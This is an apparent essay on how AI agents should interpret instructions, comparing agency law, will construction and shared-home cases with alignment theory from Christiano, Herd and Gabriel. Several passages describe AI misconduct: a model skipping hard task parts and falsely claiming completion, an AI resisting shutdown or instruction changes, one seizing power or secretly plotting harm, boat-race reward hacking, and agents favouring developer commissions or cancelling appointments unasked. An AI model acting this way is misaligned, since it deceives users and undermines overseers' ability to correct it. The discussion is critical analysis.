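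Suppose instead that the owner had ordered the agent to buy the mare and the stables then burned down. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent" to the action. An agent can therefore justify skipping an ordered purchase more easily than making a forbidden one.

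An agent may think an instruction is a mistake. An experienced dealer, for example, may believe that horses bring in most of the menagerie's visitors. The dealer may argue with the owner, and has a separate duty under the Restatement to pass on any facts the owner would want to know. But an agent must follow all of the principal's lawful instructions, so the dealer may not buy a horse on the theory that a sensible owner would want one. *Governing AI Agents* quotes a harder question from Deborah DeMott, the Duke law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement. She asks whether an agent may ignore a preference that makes no difference to the principal's finances and that the agent thinks misguided. It is hard to see why the agent should have that power, since an owner who can't stand grey horses is entitled to a menagerie without them.

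A principal who is known to regret instructions is harder to serve. Suppose the owner bans purchases after every bad week and lifts the ban after the next good one. During a ban, the agent can predict that by Friday the owner will wish the agent had bought the mare. Should the agent obey the ban or act on the wish it predicts?

In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015) gives a general account of agency in which an agent must interpret instructions in light of the principal's present wishes, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. This favours what the owner wants now, even if the agent predicts that they will change their mind. The agent can still ask whether the owner is sure, or persuade the seller to hold the mare until Friday, because both leave the decision to the owner.

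DeMott's reason is that an agent is an extension of the principal, not a substitute. Some fiduciaries, people whom the law requires to be loyal to someone else, act as substitutes and must use their own judgment about what is best for that person. An agent's principal, however, remains in charge, can send new instructions at any time and bears the legal consequences of what the agent does. An agent therefore cannot act on an attributed purpose when it knows that the principal wants something else. The agent also has no general licence to follow the principal's idealised intent, although it may well supply the information that would change the principal's mind.

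A faithful agent may still have to look beyond the words of an instruction. *Governing AI Agents* also quotes DeMott's point that some principals are vague on purpose, because they expect the agent's training to leave the agent better equipped to decide when the time comes, or because they cannot foresee everything that might happen.

An agent who looks beyond the words of an instruction may find the wrong aim. Suppose soldiers are ordered to watch a bridge and report who crosses it. They find it unguarded and blow it up, reasoning that the army must want to keep the enemy from crossing. But their commander was planning to send troops over it the next morning. The soldiers were right that the army wanted to defeat the enemy, but they didn't know why the commander had given them such a narrow task. An agent who infers a general aim from a specific instruction always takes this risk, because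 the principal may have had a reason for being specific that the agent doesn't know.

### Wills and private usage

An agent who is unsure can often ask the principal. A court interpreting a will can't ask the testator, the person who made it, but for the most part courts still try to find out what the testator actually intended. This suggests that the difficulty of knowing someone's mind is not a good enough reason to give up on actual intent. *Construction of Wills* (Dickinson, 2016), a paper by an English barrister, describes the court as sitting in the testator's armchair and reading the words in light of the facts the testator knew.

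In *Moseley v. Goodman* (1917), the Supreme Court of Tennessee faced almost the same problem as the restaurant owner's agent. E. J. Halley, who had sold liquor and cigars in Memphis, made a will two days before he died. It left $20,000 each to "Mrs. Moseley" and "Mrs. Moseley's housekeeper". Lenoir Moseley, the wife of a local cigar dealer, claimed the first gift. Her name matched the will and her sister kept house for her, but she testified that she did not know Halley.

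The other claimant was Lillian Trimble, whose husband was the cigar dealer's salesman. Halley generally called the husband "Moseley", apparently because he sold Moseley cigars and worked in a building with a large Moseley sign, and he called Mrs. Trimble "Mrs. Moseley". She managed the apartment house where Halley spent his last weeks, and she and her housekeeper had nursed him there day and night. A witness named Rothschild had once heard Halley talking about "Mrs. Moseley" and asked who she was. Halley replied that he meant Mrs. Trimble and always called her that. The jury found that Halley had meant Mrs. Trimble.

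Lenoir Moseley argued that the jury should never have heard this evidence, because the will's words already fitted a real Mrs. Moseley and Halley's habits of speech should not be used to create an ambiguity and then resolve it. Chief Justice Neil rejected the argument. There was no evidence that people in general knew Mrs. Trimble as Mrs. Moseley, but it was enough that Halley usually called her that. The opinion collects similar cases, including one from Illinois in which a man left property "to my grandchildren". He had none, but his second wife did, and he had always called them his.

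The opinion also accepts a limit on evidence of what a testator meant. In an earlier Tennessee case, a testator had left a gift to his son's "oldest daughter", and only one person fitted that description. Neil saw no objection to excluding evidence that such a testator was privately thinking of someone else. He seems to have distinguished a habit of speech from an unexpressed thought. Most of Memphis did not share Halley's habit, but his friends could observe it and tell the court about it. The members of Congress in Nelson's story, by contrast, sealed their real meaning in envelopes. An AI agent that finds the owner's habit in her old messages has the same kind of evidence as Rothschild gave.

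The English rule is different. Courts always consider the testator's circumstances, but they are more cautious about direct evidence of intention, such as what the testator told a solicitor. Section 21 of the Administration of Justice Act 1982 admits this direct evidence if part of the will is meaningless, if its language is ambiguous on its face, or if other evidence shows that the language is ambiguous in the light of the circumstances. According to a leading textbook quoted in the 2026 judgment *Peter Wilkinson v Jacqueline Ann Kirkham & Ors*, such evidence traditionally could not give words a meaning they were incapable of having, so that "black" meant "white".

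According to the textbook, recent cases have loosened this rule. It cites *Mannai*, the case about the tenant who named the wrong day. Lord Hoffmann's example there was Mrs Malaprop, a character in an eighteenth-century comedy who uses the wrong words. When she says "allegory", everyone understands that she means "alligator". English judges now also say they read wills in much the same way as contracts, by asking what the words meant in context rather than simply searching for the writer's private thoughts.

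Courts will still go to some trouble to understand an unusual writer. *Handwritten, smudged and confusing*, an account by the law firm Wards, describes the will of Veljko Aleksic, who was born in Montenegro and died in 2014 leaving about £2.75 million. He wrote it himself in imperfect English, with smudges, large unclear passages and changes in two ballpoint pens. Friends, charities, church authorities and a forensic document examiner helped to establish what he wanted. The judge remarked that "Bad English can still make a good Will", so long as the reader can understand what the testator meant.

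### Inferred and imputed intent in shared homes

Halley had someone in mind when he wrote "Mrs. Moseley", but sometimes there may be no intention to find. English judges have disagreed about what to do when that happens, in cases where unmarried couples bought a home together and later separated. The documents often show that both partners own the house but not what share each should have.

In *Stack v Dowden* (2007), a couple bought a house in both their names. Ms Dowden had paid much more towards it than Mr Stack, and they had kept most of their money separate. The House of Lords gave her a 65 per cent share. Lady Hale said the court was looking for the couple's shared intentions, "actual, inferred or imputed", in the light of all their conduct in relation to the property.

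Lord Neuberger agreed with the result but objected to the word "imputed". In his view, judges could infer from the couple's words and conduct what they intended, but should not ask what they would have intended. He thought that imputing intentions would be difficult, subjective and uncertain.

The UK Supreme Court returned to the question in *Jones v Kernott* (2011). Ms Jones and Mr Kernott had bought a house in Essex in 1985, again in both names. He moved out in 1993, and she stayed there with their two children and paid all the costs of the house for more than fourteen years. He then claimed half of it. The trial judge gave her 90 per cent, the Court of Appeal reduced this to half, and the Supreme Court restored her 90 per cent.

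All five judges agreed on the outcome, but they reached it in different ways. Lord Walker and Lady Hale pointed out that, after separating, the couple had cashed in a life insurance policy and divided the money, which helped the man buy a home of his own. They inferred that the couple had meant his share of the old house to stop growing then. Lord Kerr and Lord Wilson did not think the evidence supported this inference, so they imputed that intention to the couple instead.

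A couple who buy a house in both names are presumed to own it equally. Anyone who claims otherwise must show from evidence that the couple did not intend equal shares or stopped intending them. The court allowed imputation only if that is shown and the evidence does not show what shares they did intend. A court may then award each partner whatever share it considers fair in view of their whole course of dealing.

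As in section 2.02, the court turns to its fallback only when it cannot establish a real intention. But a reasonable agent who doesn't know what the principal means still makes the best available guess, while a court that awards fair shares no longer tries to guess what the couple intended. Lord Kerr said that deciding what is fair has nothing to do with finding out what the couple thought.

Lord Walker and Lady Hale thought that the difference between inferring and imputing an intention may be small in many cases, and Lord Collins observed that one person's inference will be another's imputation. That is true when the evidence is thin, as the disagreement about the insurance policy shows. But an inference needs evidence that the person had the intention, while an imputation needs a reason why it is fair or sensible to treat them as if they did. Suppose a user who has never thought about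 breakfast asks an AI agent for a hotel near a conference. If the agent books breakfast and reports that the user wanted it, it presents its own choice as the user's. It would be more accurate to report that it assumed the user would want breakfast.

### Agency law as a model for AI agents

Legal scholars have begun to apply agency law to AI. *Governing AI Agents* considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platform the agent may use, what it may sell or how it may attract customers. Even an agent that avoided everything illegal would still have to make most of these decisions. The article therefore suggests giving the agent an overarching duty of loyalty to the user, and perhaps also training it to be uncertain about the user's goals so that it asks about them more often.

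Loyalty matters to interpretation because an agent can exploit a gap in its instructions. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another seller offers the identical model for $300. Perhaps the more expensive seller pays the agent's developer a commission, or supports a cause that the developer trained the agent to favour. Because the purchase is within budget, the user may never know that anything went wrong.

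This example shows a weakness of attributed purpose. A reasonable buyer with a limit of $450 might well be content to pay $350, so an agent that asks only what such a buyer would accept could favour someone else. Section 2.02 prevents this by making the duty of loyalty part of the context in which the agent reads the instruction. A loyal agent would assume this user would prefer to keep the extra $50.

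*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares how law and computer science handle incomplete instructions. Lawyers rely on implied authority, which covers what an agent reasonably understands the task to need. AI developers train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai think this training omits two things that agency law takes seriously, and they want developers to add both: loyalty to the user, and disclosure to outsiders that the agent is acting for someone. Developers' published rules may also let a company that deploys an agent override its users, in which case the agent may legally be working for the company.

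These writers all borrow selectively from agency law. Desai and Riedl treat it as a specification of goals to meet and harms to avoid, but oppose applying it directly to software, which can't agree to act for a principal or fear being sued for its mistakes as a human agent can. They also warn that treating software as a legal agent would help companies avoid responsibility. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, but the tribunal rejected its argument that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

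Section 2.02 raises a more specific problem because its sequence starts with what the agent knows. *Governing AI Agents* points out that it is unclear how to establish what an AI agent "knows" or "should know", and that researchers are still working on this. One could avoid looking inside the model by asking what was in the records available to it, though this might demand a great deal. Nobody expects a human assistant to read ten years of the owner's emails before cancelling a delivery, but an AI agent could search them in moments. If a reasonable agent in that position would search them, it will find private habits that a human assistant would have missed, and the reasonable reading will more often match what the owner actually meant.

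Agency law can also require an agent to ask for clarification, but it doesn't provide a precise test of when. Desai and Riedl describe a reporter who used Operator, an early AI agent from OpenAI, to shop for eggs. OpenAI had designed it to ask before any significant or irreversible action, but it bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery and taxes, without consulting the reporter. An agent that confirmed every step would prevent this but would be tiresome to use, and *Governing AI Agents* notes that frequent questions reduce the value of delegating. Desai and Riedl distinguish between clarifying how far the agent's authority extends, which it can do when it receives the instruction, and seeking confirmation just before it acts. The restaurant owner's agent needs to ask which delivery she means as soon as it reads her message, while there is still time to cancel either one.

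### Liability and outsiders

Agency law includes rules for how agents should interpret instructions, but it also determines who pays when something goes wrong and protects the third parties agents deal with. It relies on reasonableness partly because of these other purposes.

An agent who acts within their authority can recover their costs from the principal. Desai and Riedl describe an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although others charge $100 and $75. The boss might have preferred a cheaper service, but the choice was probably reasonable in the circumstances, so the boss has to reimburse the assistant. If the boss had set a limit of $100, the assistant might have to bear the extra $50. It would be unfair to make assistants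 pay whenever they failed to guess an unstated preference, and a test of reasonableness avoids this.

An AI agent has no money to lose, so this reason for the test doesn't apply to the software itself, though it may apply to the company that supplies it. If the agent cancels the food on its first day with the restaurant owner, someone has to decide whether she or the company should pay for the ruined evening, and it seems sensible to ask whether the agent's reading was reasonable. But that question arises after a mistake, and it doesn't follow that the agent should have aimed at anything other than what she meant.

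Outsiders need protection because they usually cannot see the principal's instructions. Desai and Riedl observe that nobody could safely deal with an agent if principals could enforce the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the rest. The law therefore recognises "apparent authority", which binds a principal to what an agent does if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. DeMott adds that private limits on an agent's authority do not bind outsiders who are unaware of them, and that a principal's earlier consent can bind the principal to a transaction they no longer want.

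Even actual authority can commit principals to terms they have never thought about. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports a case about homeowners whose roofers had ordered, opened and installed packages of shingles. The manufacturer had printed terms on the packaging, including a requirement to settle disputes by arbitration. The court held that the terms bound the homeowners because they had hired the roofers to buy and install shingles, and accepting the terms of sale was part of that job. Probably few of the homeowners had any intention about arbitration. The decision makes sense because it lets manufacturers deal with roofers, but it would be a poor guide to what the homeowners wanted.

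The same distinction applies to the restaurant. If the agent cancels the food from the owner's usual account, the wholesaler may be entitled to rely on the cancellation whatever she had in mind. The agent should therefore take care over what it writes to the wholesaler, who will read it as any reasonable supplier would. But that doesn't justify reading the owner's own message the same way, because the wholesaler never sees it, and under section 2.02 an agent who knows what she means by it must follow that meaning.

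## What alignment theorists mean by doing what a person wants

Under agency law, an agent who knows what the principal means must act on that meaning. AI researchers have a similar aim called intent alignment, but its usual definition covers what an AI is trying to do, not how well it understands its instructions.

The definition comes from Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's team for aligning language models. In 2018 he wrote that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, he repeated the definition and called the property "intent alignment". The name can mislead readers familiar with legal theory, because "intent" here refers to the AI's intent. What the operator wants is also broader than what the operator meant by a particular sentence.

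### Apples and oranges

In Christiano's example, an AI buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Was the AI trying to do what the operator wanted?

Philosophers distinguish two readings of the question of whether this AI was trying to do what the operator wants. On the *de re* reading, it was not, because the operator in fact wants oranges and the AI wasn't trying to get oranges. On the *de dicto* reading, it was, because it was trying to do "what the operator wants", whatever that turned out to be, and chose apples only because it believed the operator wanted them. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, and so counts this AI as aligned.

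An aligned AI tries to do what its operator actually wants, but it can be mistaken about what that is. Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries hard but sometimes misunderstands an instruction or overlooks a side effect. Learning more about the operator would make this person a better assistant, but not a more aligned one.

Suppose two agents receive the restaurant owner's message, and both cancel the food although she meant the flowers. One believes she meant the food, because most owners would. It is aligned but mistaken, like the AI that bought apples. The other has read her old messages and knows she meant the flowers, but it cancels the food because that is what a reasonable owner would have meant. This agent is not aligned with her, since it has knowingly replaced her aim with someone else's.

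On Christiano's account, an aligned AI also tries to do what the operator wants when it decides whether to ask a question. It considers how much the choice matters to the operator, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be. So an agent is not aligned if it avoids finding out what its owner wants, for example by leaving her messages unread so that it can keep relying on what a reasonable owner would want.

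Unlike section 2.02, Christiano's definition doesn't require an agent to interpret instructions reasonably. If an agent sincerely inferred from the owner's horoscope that she wanted every delivery cancelled, it would have no authority to cancel them under section 2.02, because no reasonable agent would read her message that way. It would still be aligned in Christiano's sense, though incompetent.

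The owner may also have told her agent to do what any reasonable owner would want whenever she is unclear. The agent can then follow her actual intent by following the attributed purpose, which matters because she chose it as a fallback.

The two agents that cancel the food behave identically, so telling them apart requires finding out what each believed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, describes some evidence of this kind. A researcher gave large, loosely specified tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. The model often skipped the harder parts and then claimed to have finished. But when the researcher asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. This suggests that the model had not simply misunderstood what its user wanted, though the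 researcher is unsure how clearly it had those wishes in mind while working.

According to the same essay, many people consider current models well aligned, in the sense that they genuinely try to do what they are supposed to do. One of its examples is "obeying a reasonable interpretation of instructions". This standard is looser than Christiano's, because a reasonable interpretation may not be what the user meant.

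### How wrong an aligned AI can be

Christiano sets no limit on how wrong an aligned AI may be about what its operator wants. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to online debates about AI safety, objected to this. He imagined an AI with a hand-written procedure for inferring what its user wants, which generally works but fails to detect that the user objects to "mindcrime", meaning causing suffering to conscious minds inside a computer simulation. Christiano did not think this failure made the AI misaligned, because it would be trying to do what the user wants and making a moral error. Dai replied that some errors must be so severe that we would no longer say the AI was trying to do what the user wants, and asked where the line was.

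Dai suggested measuring how much of the physically achievable value the AI would secure with unlimited computing power. Christiano answered that we would learn nothing from this about how the AI behaves in the real world. An AI with unlimited computing power would not have the problem they were discussing, an imperfect model of people.

Christiano had no formal definition to offer instead. He argued that nobody is likely to build an AI that knows every relevant fact about our preferences, so anyone who talks about aligned AI must have a milder standard in mind. For instance, an aligned AI might reasonably weigh the burden of asking people what they want against the value of their answers. But nobody had yet stated such a standard convincingly, and there might be no sharp line between success and failure. Christiano was more confident about extreme cases, such as an AI that secretly plots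 to kill everyone. It hides the plot because it knows that people don't want it to succeed, so it is not aligned.

This answer covers the agent that knows the owner means the flowers, but not an agent whose only idea of what she wants is a fixed profile of the typical restaurant owner. The designers of that second agent could describe it as trying to do what she wants, but it would cancel the same orders as an agent designed to track attributed purpose. A practical test would be to show the agent twenty messages in which she calls her flowers "the delivery". If the messages change its interpretation, it was using the typical owner as evidence of what she wants. If nothing she writes can change its interpretation, it is using the typical owner as its standard.

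Dai also worried that the definition would make people neglect understanding human values, since it treats failures of understanding as failures of competence. Christiano first defended the narrow definition partly by arguing that a broader one would include less urgent problems. He later agreed that a definition was a bad way to settle which research matters most, but still wanted a separate word for the problem of building an AI that tries to do the right thing.

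### Wants for the task and wants overall

Christiano concedes that "what the operator wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying". One difficulty is deciding whether the agent should serve only the want behind the current task or all of the operator's wants together. The owner wants the agent to cancel an order, but she also wants her restaurant to prosper, and perhaps to work less and see more of her family.

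The two can lead to very different behaviour. Christiano expects that an AI that effectively pursued his long-term values would probably take power away from him in the short term, so that it could expand faster and keep him safer. Someone who had only asked for help with a delivery would presumably be horrified by this. Christiano would call this AI aligned, but not "corrigible", which roughly means willing to let people correct it.

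In *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, alignment researcher Seth Herd uses the narrower term "personal intent alignment" for the more modest goal, in which an AI serves the short-term wants of particular people. Herd distinguishes this from "value alignment", in which an AI acts independently on values close enough to humanity's. Herd thinks that people who expect alignment to be fairly easy usually have personal intent alignment in mind, while their critics usually mean value alignment.

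Herd illustrates the narrower goal with a good employee. An employee who has to increase sales of one product won't do it by taking customers from the company's other product, because the boss might not want that. The same employee may be quite sure that the boss longs for a holiday, but won't arrange a month's cover without asking. The employee uses what they know about the boss's wider wants to rule out bad ways of doing the task, but not to give themselves a new one. This is a sensible way for an agent to use the ladder of intentions behind an instruction. The owner's wish to save money can help her agent choose between two ways of cancelling the flowers, but it doesn't entitle the agent to cancel her insurance.

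*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws a related distinction between preferences about how good something is of its kind and preferences all things considered, and proposes that AI systems should learn which of the two applies to a particular decision. A user who asks an agent to sharpen an angry letter to her landlord wants a better angry letter, though all things considered, she might prefer not to send it. The agent can raise that possibility, but if it quietly makes the letter milder, it isn't doing what she asked.

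A more radical objection is that people's wants don't fit together well enough for an AI to be aligned with them. *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, an essay from October 2025, gives the example of "Optimize this processor", an instruction that leaves the AI to decide how far to go and what to sacrifice. The AI can ask, but the reply will contain new ambiguities, so at some point it must use its own judgment. The essay argues that if an AI always resolved these questions in ways its developers would endorse, it would in effect be following their coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. It also argues that an AI that did anything less would eventually depart from what they want.

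Herd agreed that long-term intent is mostly incoherent, because people don't have many long-term intentions. Herd uses "intent alignment" to mean following instructions as the person intended them, which seems coherent enough. The owner can have a definite intention about her flowers without having worked out what she wants from life. The processor is a harder case, because its owner may never have considered some of the trade-offs. But the AI could propose a plan and let the owner choose, which requires a much less complete theory of the owner's values than the essay assumes.

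### Gabriel's six targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI could be aligned with. The table lists them next to the terms used here.

| Gabriel's target | What the AI does | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person instructs it to do | Literal reading |
| Expressed intentions | What the person intends it to do | Actual intent |
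| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Evidence of actual wants |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Idealised intent |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | None |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | None |

The list doesn't include attributed purpose. Gabriel's account of intentions comes closest. To grasp what someone intends, an AI may need to understand the culture, institutions and practices that allow people to understand implied meanings. This is knowledge about people in general, but Gabriel wants the AI to use it to work out what this person intends, so what a reasonable person would mean is only evidence of that intention.

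Gabriel has objections to all six targets. Literal instructions fail as they did for King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. An AI trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Revealed preferences are hard to infer, because many different goals would explain the same behaviour, and people rarely reveal what they would want in an emergency. People may also choose things that harm them, or want little because they have had little. Informed preferences avoid some of these mistakes, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. And an AI shouldn't act on my interests alone, because it might be in my interest to steal.

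The objections to following intentions are the most relevant here. A person's intentions may be irrational, misinformed or harmful, and an AI that works much faster than people may be unable to get continuous direction from them. Gabriel therefore favours combining some direction from the person with moral constraints. One model is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may do as they wish unless they harm others.

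These are mostly reasons to limit what an AI does with someone's intent, not to replace that intent with a reasonable person's aim. Replacing it would sometimes be dangerous. Suppose a user asks which common medicines are lethal when combined. A reasonable person would usually ask this to avoid an accident, so an agent that looked only for a reasonable purpose would be inclined to answer. If the user's earlier messages describe a plan to poison a neighbour, the agent needs to recognise that intention to refuse. A purposivist could include those messages in the context, but would then have to imagine a reasonable person who is planning a murder, and it is much simpler to ask what this user is trying to do.

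### Following instructions and checking

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (May 2024), Herd argues for building an AI whose main goal is to follow its principal's instructions. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Herd calls one version of the proposal "do what I mean and check".

The AI would first learn what people tend to mean by what they say, much as language models already do. Engineers would then make following that meaning its goal, without needing to teach it anyone's deeper wants or solve ethics. Since people use words differently, the AI would also check its reading with the person giving the instruction. When the boss first asks for some reports, Herd's good employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where they will find the information and when they will finish. The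 AI would likewise start with something close to a reasonable reading, but treat it as a guess about what this particular person meant and let them correct it.

Checking matters even more if the AI's own goals are slightly wrong. People can ask it how it would interpret various commands, tell it to explain what it believes, and shut it down for repairs. Herd estimated in 2024 that language models understood what people meant more than 90 per cent of the time, and thought this might be good enough if the people instructing them were careful. The argument depends on AI improving slowly enough for people to notice and correct mistakes. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* similarly describes the goal as roughly to build systems that follow our instructions in safe ways, and argues that this tolerates more error than building an AI that pursues long-term goals of its own.

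A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd was less confident that the approach would be easy. Developers train models to carry out the last instruction they received. A capable AI whose top priority is to fetch the coffee has a reason to stop anyone from changing its instructions, because a new instruction might keep it from fetching the coffee. One remedy is to make it care more about following the next instruction, but this gives it a reason to resist being shut down, because it couldn't follow any instructions afterward. Herd tentatively proposes a ranked list of standing orders, while admitting that this feels "uncomfortably like a clumsy hack". The AI's first priority would be to shut down if told to, its second to remain open to new instructions, and its third to pursue the current one.

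Other problems concern the people giving the instructions. The AI has to recognise its principal, even when someone is impersonating them, and know what to do if the principal dies, if several principals disagree, or if the principal asks for something foolish or malicious. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Herd worries about combining this with training to follow instructions and solve hard problems. An AI with a lasting memory could reason about how these goals fit together and reach conclusions its developers did not expect.

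Herd still prefers instruction-following to value alignment for the first AGI, but thinks it would be better not to build one yet. Most of these doubts are about whether an AI will remain obedient and whom it should obey. They give little support to attributed purpose, since an AI that has learned to resist correction could just as well claim that a reasonable principal would want it to resist. The exception is the problem of several principals, which was one of the main reasons lawyers gave up on actual intent.

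### Whether the legal reasons apply to AI

Lawyers replaced the legislature's actual intent with an objective one for four reasons. A legislature has many minds, judges can't see into them, the people a statute binds need fair notice of what it requires, and judges need something to stop them from finding whatever purpose they prefer.

When one person instructs her own agent, the agent doesn't have to reconcile the intentions of many people. It still can't see into her mind, but this is a much less serious problem because it can ask her what she means. If it can't reach her, what most owners would mean may be its best evidence, though she may have meant something else.

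The problem of many minds also arises in organisations. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator. Suppose three partners own the restaurant, share the agent, and have agreed to tell it to "keep food costs down". One wants cheaper ingredients, another wants smaller portions, and the third agreed just so the meeting would end. Organisations often have a rule about who decides, and if the partners have put the chef in charge of food orders, the agent can ask the chef. That is simpler than working out what a reasonable group of partners would be aiming at. Attributed purpose is most useful when the partners share no intention on the point and have no such rule.

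Two papers ask whose interests an AI should serve, which is a separate question from what the user meant. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences, goals and well-being of other people. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AI should follow democratically determined values, because these have broad support. If a landlord tells an agent to write an illegal eviction notice, the tenant needs the agent to refuse. It would be more honest for the agent to explain its refusal and then offer to write a lawful notice than to assume that a reasonable landlord would want a lawful one and write that instead.

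Outsiders have a stronger claim to the reasonable reading when they have seen the instruction and relied on it. Suppose the owner posts a notice telling her staff that the agent will approve any request for leave made "in good time". A waiter gives three weeks' notice and books a flight. If the owner privately meant three months, it would be unfair for the agent to apply her meaning, even if it knew what she meant, because the staff are in much the same position as citizens reading a statute.

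Developers' general rules resemble statutes even more closely. Several people may write them, they apply to a vast number of conversations, and the model normally can't consult the writers mid-conversation. Users and businesses also rely on the published version. If a developer published a rule but privately trained its model to apply a secret meaning, it would be acting like Congress in Nelson's story of the sealed envelopes. A developer can revise an unclear rule far more quickly than a legislature can amend a statute, but all four legal reasons still have some force here. Kolt and colleagues note that a principle such as "uphold fairness" comes with only a few short scenarios to guide the model, and they propose using legal methods of interpretation to clarify such rules.

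The worry that judges will find whatever purpose they prefer also applies to AI agents. An agent that claims to know what its user deeply wants can justify almost anything, like the one Herd imagines that cancels all the day's appointments because the user mentioned needing rest. Asking what a hypothetical reasonable user would want is not much of a safeguard, since that user might also have wanted a rest. Checking with the real user is better, because she can say no. An auditor reviewing thousands of conversations usually can't ask the users what they meant, and may have to judge the agent by whether its readings were reasonable. As with liability, this standard is for judging the agent afterwards, and the agent shouldn't aim for it when interpreting instructions.

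Kolt and colleagues group purposivism and intentionalism together and don't take sides between theories of law, so they leave the choice between the two open. But they stress that law has different rules for different roles, and a designer could likewise have an agent interpret instructions differently depending on the role of the person who gave them. If the developer's published rule requires the agent to confirm "large" cancellations, the agent could read "large" in light of the rule's public purpose and still read the owner's phrase "the Friday delivery" as the owner meant it.

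## When the person's intent is confused, contradictory or missing

An agent can read the owner's phrase as she meant it only if she meant something definite, and doing what she meant will help her only if she has the facts right. Often people are wrong about what will achieve their aim, or about which thing they are pointing at. They may also want two things they can't have together, have no view on the point at issue, or want something tonight that they will regret tomorrow. Even perfect knowledge of the person's mind would not solve these problems, but asking them a question often does.

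### The wrong box

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks a friend for it, but the friend knows the diamond is in box B. The friend could advise Fred to ask for box B, let him look inside both, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. The friend could also let Fred make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. But a friend who hands over box A and sees no problem, because Fred chose it, is not really helping him.

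Fred intends to get box A and also intends to get the diamond, so an intentionalist has two intentions to choose from. As with the restaurant owner who wrongly thinks she is closed on Friday, "follow the intent" gives no single answer, because the specific aim and the more general aim behind it require different actions.

An intentionalist needs a further rule about when a general aim may displace a specific one, and Fred's intentions may not supply it, because he has never considered what his friend should do if Fred is mistaken. Always favoring the general aim would get Fred the diamond, which seems right if he wants box A only as a way of getting it. But the diamond may also be a means to something else, as on the ladder of intentions. If Fred plans to propose with it to a woman who the friend knows dislikes diamonds, the same reasoning would have the friend hand over neither box and look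 for a different gem. The friend may also be wrong about why Fred chose box A, which he may want for its carved lid.

A purposivist asks what a reasonable person choosing between the boxes would want. That is surely the diamond, so the purposivist hands over box B. This suits Fred if he wants the diamond, as most people would, but not if he wants the lid.

The friend can avoid the difficulty by telling Fred where the diamond is, unless Fred won't listen. Yudkowsky imagines him refusing to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, even though he would be indignant to find box A empty. In that case the friend should probably give him box A, because Fred has had his chance to hear the facts and stands to lose only a diamond.

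### Pointing at the wrong picture

The philosopher David Kaplan imagined pointing, without turning round, at the place on his wall where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had long hung. Kaplan says that it is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century, but someone has replaced Carnap's picture with one of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice-president. *Demonstratives* (Speaks, 2014) quotes Kaplan's verdict that the remark is about Agnew's picture and is not true, "no matter how hard I intend Carnap's picture".

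The case is awkward for the view that a speaker's intention settles what "that" refers to. Michaelson (2013), in *This and That*, points out that Kaplan intends to refer both to his picture of Carnap and to the picture behind him. Kaplan wrongly thinks these are the same picture, so appealing to his intention selects both pictures or neither.

Kaplan at first concluded that the pointing determines what he refers to. According to Seltzer's *Demonstrative Reference*, Kaplan later gave this role to the "directing intention" behind the gesture, at least when the speaker can perceive the object, and treated the gesture as only an aid to communication. This leaves the Carnap case open, since Kaplan isn't looking at the wall. The philosopher Kent Bach replied that what counts is the intention Kaplan expected his audience to recognise, which was to talk about the picture he was pointing at. Seltzer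 objects that Bach has defined this intention so that it always matches whatever the speaker refers to, which means nothing could count against the theory.

King requires both an intention and a reasonable hearer who could recognise it, which is why "she" referred to no one at the crowded ocean festival. Pointing is too crude to settle the reference alone, because a finger aimed at a friend is also aimed at the friend's jacket. People often refer to someone without pointing. In one of King's examples, you have recently lost your father, and the two of you used to watch the New York Giants together. An advertisement for Giants tickets comes on TV, you look pained, and I say, "I know you miss him." I have referred to your father without any gesture, because you can easily tell whom I mean.

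King's condition about the hearer prevents speakers from referring to things that nobody could identify, but it doesn't determine which of Kaplan's two intentions should count. Michaelson reports that King therefore concluded that conflicting intentions make reference fail, so "that" refers to nothing in the Carnap case.

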